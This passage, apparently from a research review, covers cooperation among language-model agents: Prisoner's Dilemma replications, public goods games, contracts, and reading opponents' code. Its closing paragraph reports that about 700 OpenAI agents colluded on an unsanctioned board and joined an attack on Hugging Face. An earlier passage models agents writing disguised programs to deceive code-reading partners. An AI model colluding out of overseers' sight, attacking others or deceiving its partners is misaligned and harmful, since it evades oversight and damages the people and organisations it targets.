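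With ChatGPT-4o's strategies, for example, aggressive players earned 1.81 a round against each other, while cooperative players earned 1.55 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against each other. In the population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, an aggressive player earns 2.09 a round against cooperative players and 2.26 against neutral ones, and averages 1.94 across its eleven opponents. A cooperative player earns 2.99 against neutral players and also averages 1.94. Neither attitude has an advantage over the other at the start, and the aggressive one took over in 66% of runs, close to its starting share of 67%.

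In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the protocol on four newer models with 500 runs per condition. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with an entirely aggressive population with the plainest of three prompt styles.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected by chance* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
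| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4o (2025 study) | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |

Zúñiga Bolívar's main finding is that cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, when populations started with equal shares of each attitude and played without errors. This count isn't very informative, because cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically and split the wins. But the aggressive attitude took over less often than expected by chance in all twelve combinations, even when it started with a majority. By this measure, newer models were no more likely than older ones to produce aggressive populations.

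Random errors weaken that conclusion, because they made aggressive takeovers more common in all twelve combinations from an equal start. With errors and an aggressive majority, the takeover rate was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 41% for its predecessor.

Mistakes do so much damage because reciprocal strategies retaliate as if the mistakes were deliberate. If two tit-for-tat players each have a 10% error rate, they retaliate for each other's errors until all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each averages 2.25 points per round over a long match. Two unconditional cooperators would average 2.89 at the same error rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged only 2.07 against each other, and ChatGPT-4o's averaged 2.62. Neither study tested whether visible code helps more in such conditions than in an error-free game, but it might, because an agent that could read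 its opponent's program could tell a mistake from a planned defection.

One prompt style asked the model to criticize its first strategy and rewrite it. When populations started with an aggressive majority, this raised the share of aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar sees a danger here because a technique for improving strategies also makes aggression more viable. But the rewritten "aggressive" strategies were much less aggressive. They earned 2.43 a round against each other, compared with 1.00 before the rewrite, so a population of only these strategies would still do quite well.

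Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does, but the evidence for this is weaker. With the plain prompt and an equal start, only Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from the others, and one of the models it differed from was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google also makes. Differences in programming skill may also have affected the results, because each model wrote the code for its own strategies, whereas ChatGPT-4o wrote all the code in the 2025 study.

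The protocol gives a useful baseline for the matches between Kimi-K2 programs. Models that never see an opponent's code still write mostly reciprocal strategies, and these usually beat aggressive ones in a long Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the cooperation among Kimi-K2's agents would therefore plausibly have occurred even if the agents could not read each other's code.

### Whether more capable models cooperate less

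The Willis protocol assigns each agent an attitude, so it measures how well a model's aggressive strategies perform, not how inclined the model is to cooperate. Other studies let the model choose its attitude.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round to keep or contribute to a common pool, which grew by 60% and was shared equally. Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. This suggests that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at the highest. Its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, which is below the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished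 anyone. Punishment, which cost the punisher 1 token and the victim 3, probably accounts for part of that loss.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the broadest comparison across generations, testing 25 models on 38 games. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends. The moves were labeled with neutral letters, so the word "Cooperate" can't explain them either.

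The figures for the largest models are less certain. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and four Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. But these models played only against fixed strategies and only once in each condition. The smaller models also played against each other, so a gap between a large model and a small one may partly reflect different opponents.

A model's pattern of cooperation may matter more than its overall rate. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles that of a player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner until the last round and then defects. A model that plans ahead in this way gives its partners more reason to want visible code or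 a contract.

Larger groups are a harder case. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three current models write selfish and collective strategies for games with up to 256 players. Players could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones. The researchers then simulated 512 users who copied whichever model and attitude, selfish or collective, seemed to be earning more. In groups of 64, the populations ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low payoffs.

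The payoffs explain much of this. In the study's public goods game, a player gives up 1 point to contribute, and the group receives 2 points to share. In a group of four, the contributor gets half a point back and so loses half a point. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 and loses nearly the full point, although everyone would still earn twice as much if all contributed. Tit-for-tat helps little because a player can't single out the free-riders. The models are from about the same generation, so the study shows an effect of group size rather than a trend over time.

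Most of the models that defected in CoopEval's plain games did well once they had contracts, so low cooperation without a mechanism is not necessarily a failure. Deals depend on whether an agent cooperates when cooperation has become worthwhile.

### Skill and trust

One view is that these devices will work better as models improve. A model that is better at reading code would misjudge fewer programs, so an honest conditional cooperator would lose fewer deals. Better reasoning would also correct the errors that held back the weaker models in CoopEval. An agent that finds harder proofs could get more actions past the Airlock under the same contract. Better proof writing could also bring FairBot's method closer to practical use, though probably not for large neural networks.

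The weakness in this argument is that the same skills help an exploiter. In the earlier reading game, a conditional cooperator averages 1 + 2a and a disguised defector 1 + 4m, where a and m are their chances of passing for a cooperator. Suppose a is 0.7 and the best disguise works 20% of the time. Honesty then earns 2.4 and deception 1.8. If more capable models raise a to 0.95 but also write disguises that work half the time, honesty earns 2.9 and deception 3.0. Readers have become better on ordinary programs, and yet it now pays to deceive them. (The numbers are invented, because no experiment has measured how fast the two abilities grow relative to each other.)

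The opposing view is that a lack of trust limits cooperation between agents, and that greater skill won't fix this. Reading a program well doesn't help an agent if a different program runs. CoopEval supports this view for simple contracts. Once software guaranteed the terms, most models from 2025 could propose a workable contract, sign it and cooperate, so a reliable enforcer would have helped them more than greater intelligence.

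Across the eight models Yadav and colleagues tested, general capability barely correlated with success at sharing information (r = 0.16), and o3 reached 17% of the best possible result while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to do the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the result was 15%. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't rule out a strong link between capability and cooperation. The o3 results are better evidence than the correlation that a capable model can fail at a task it is able to do because it doesn't help.

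This isn't quite a failure of trust, however, because o3 lost nothing by helping and took no risk. A small bonus for each truthful answer, in effect a side payment, was enough to get such models to share. This suggests that a contract can give models a reason to cooperate even when neither a lack of skill nor a fear of exploitation is stopping them.

The right view depends on the device. Most recent models already have the skill to use simple contracts, but they lack enforcement that both sides can rely on. Visible code is further from working, because secure hardware could prove which network is running but would not make that network easier to understand.

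Agents that already share a goal may not need to read each other's code or make binding agreements. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. It also found that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently without any binding agreement. Visible code and contracts matter most when agents' goals conflict, so keeping them away from AI systems would not prevent collusion among agents that already share a goal.
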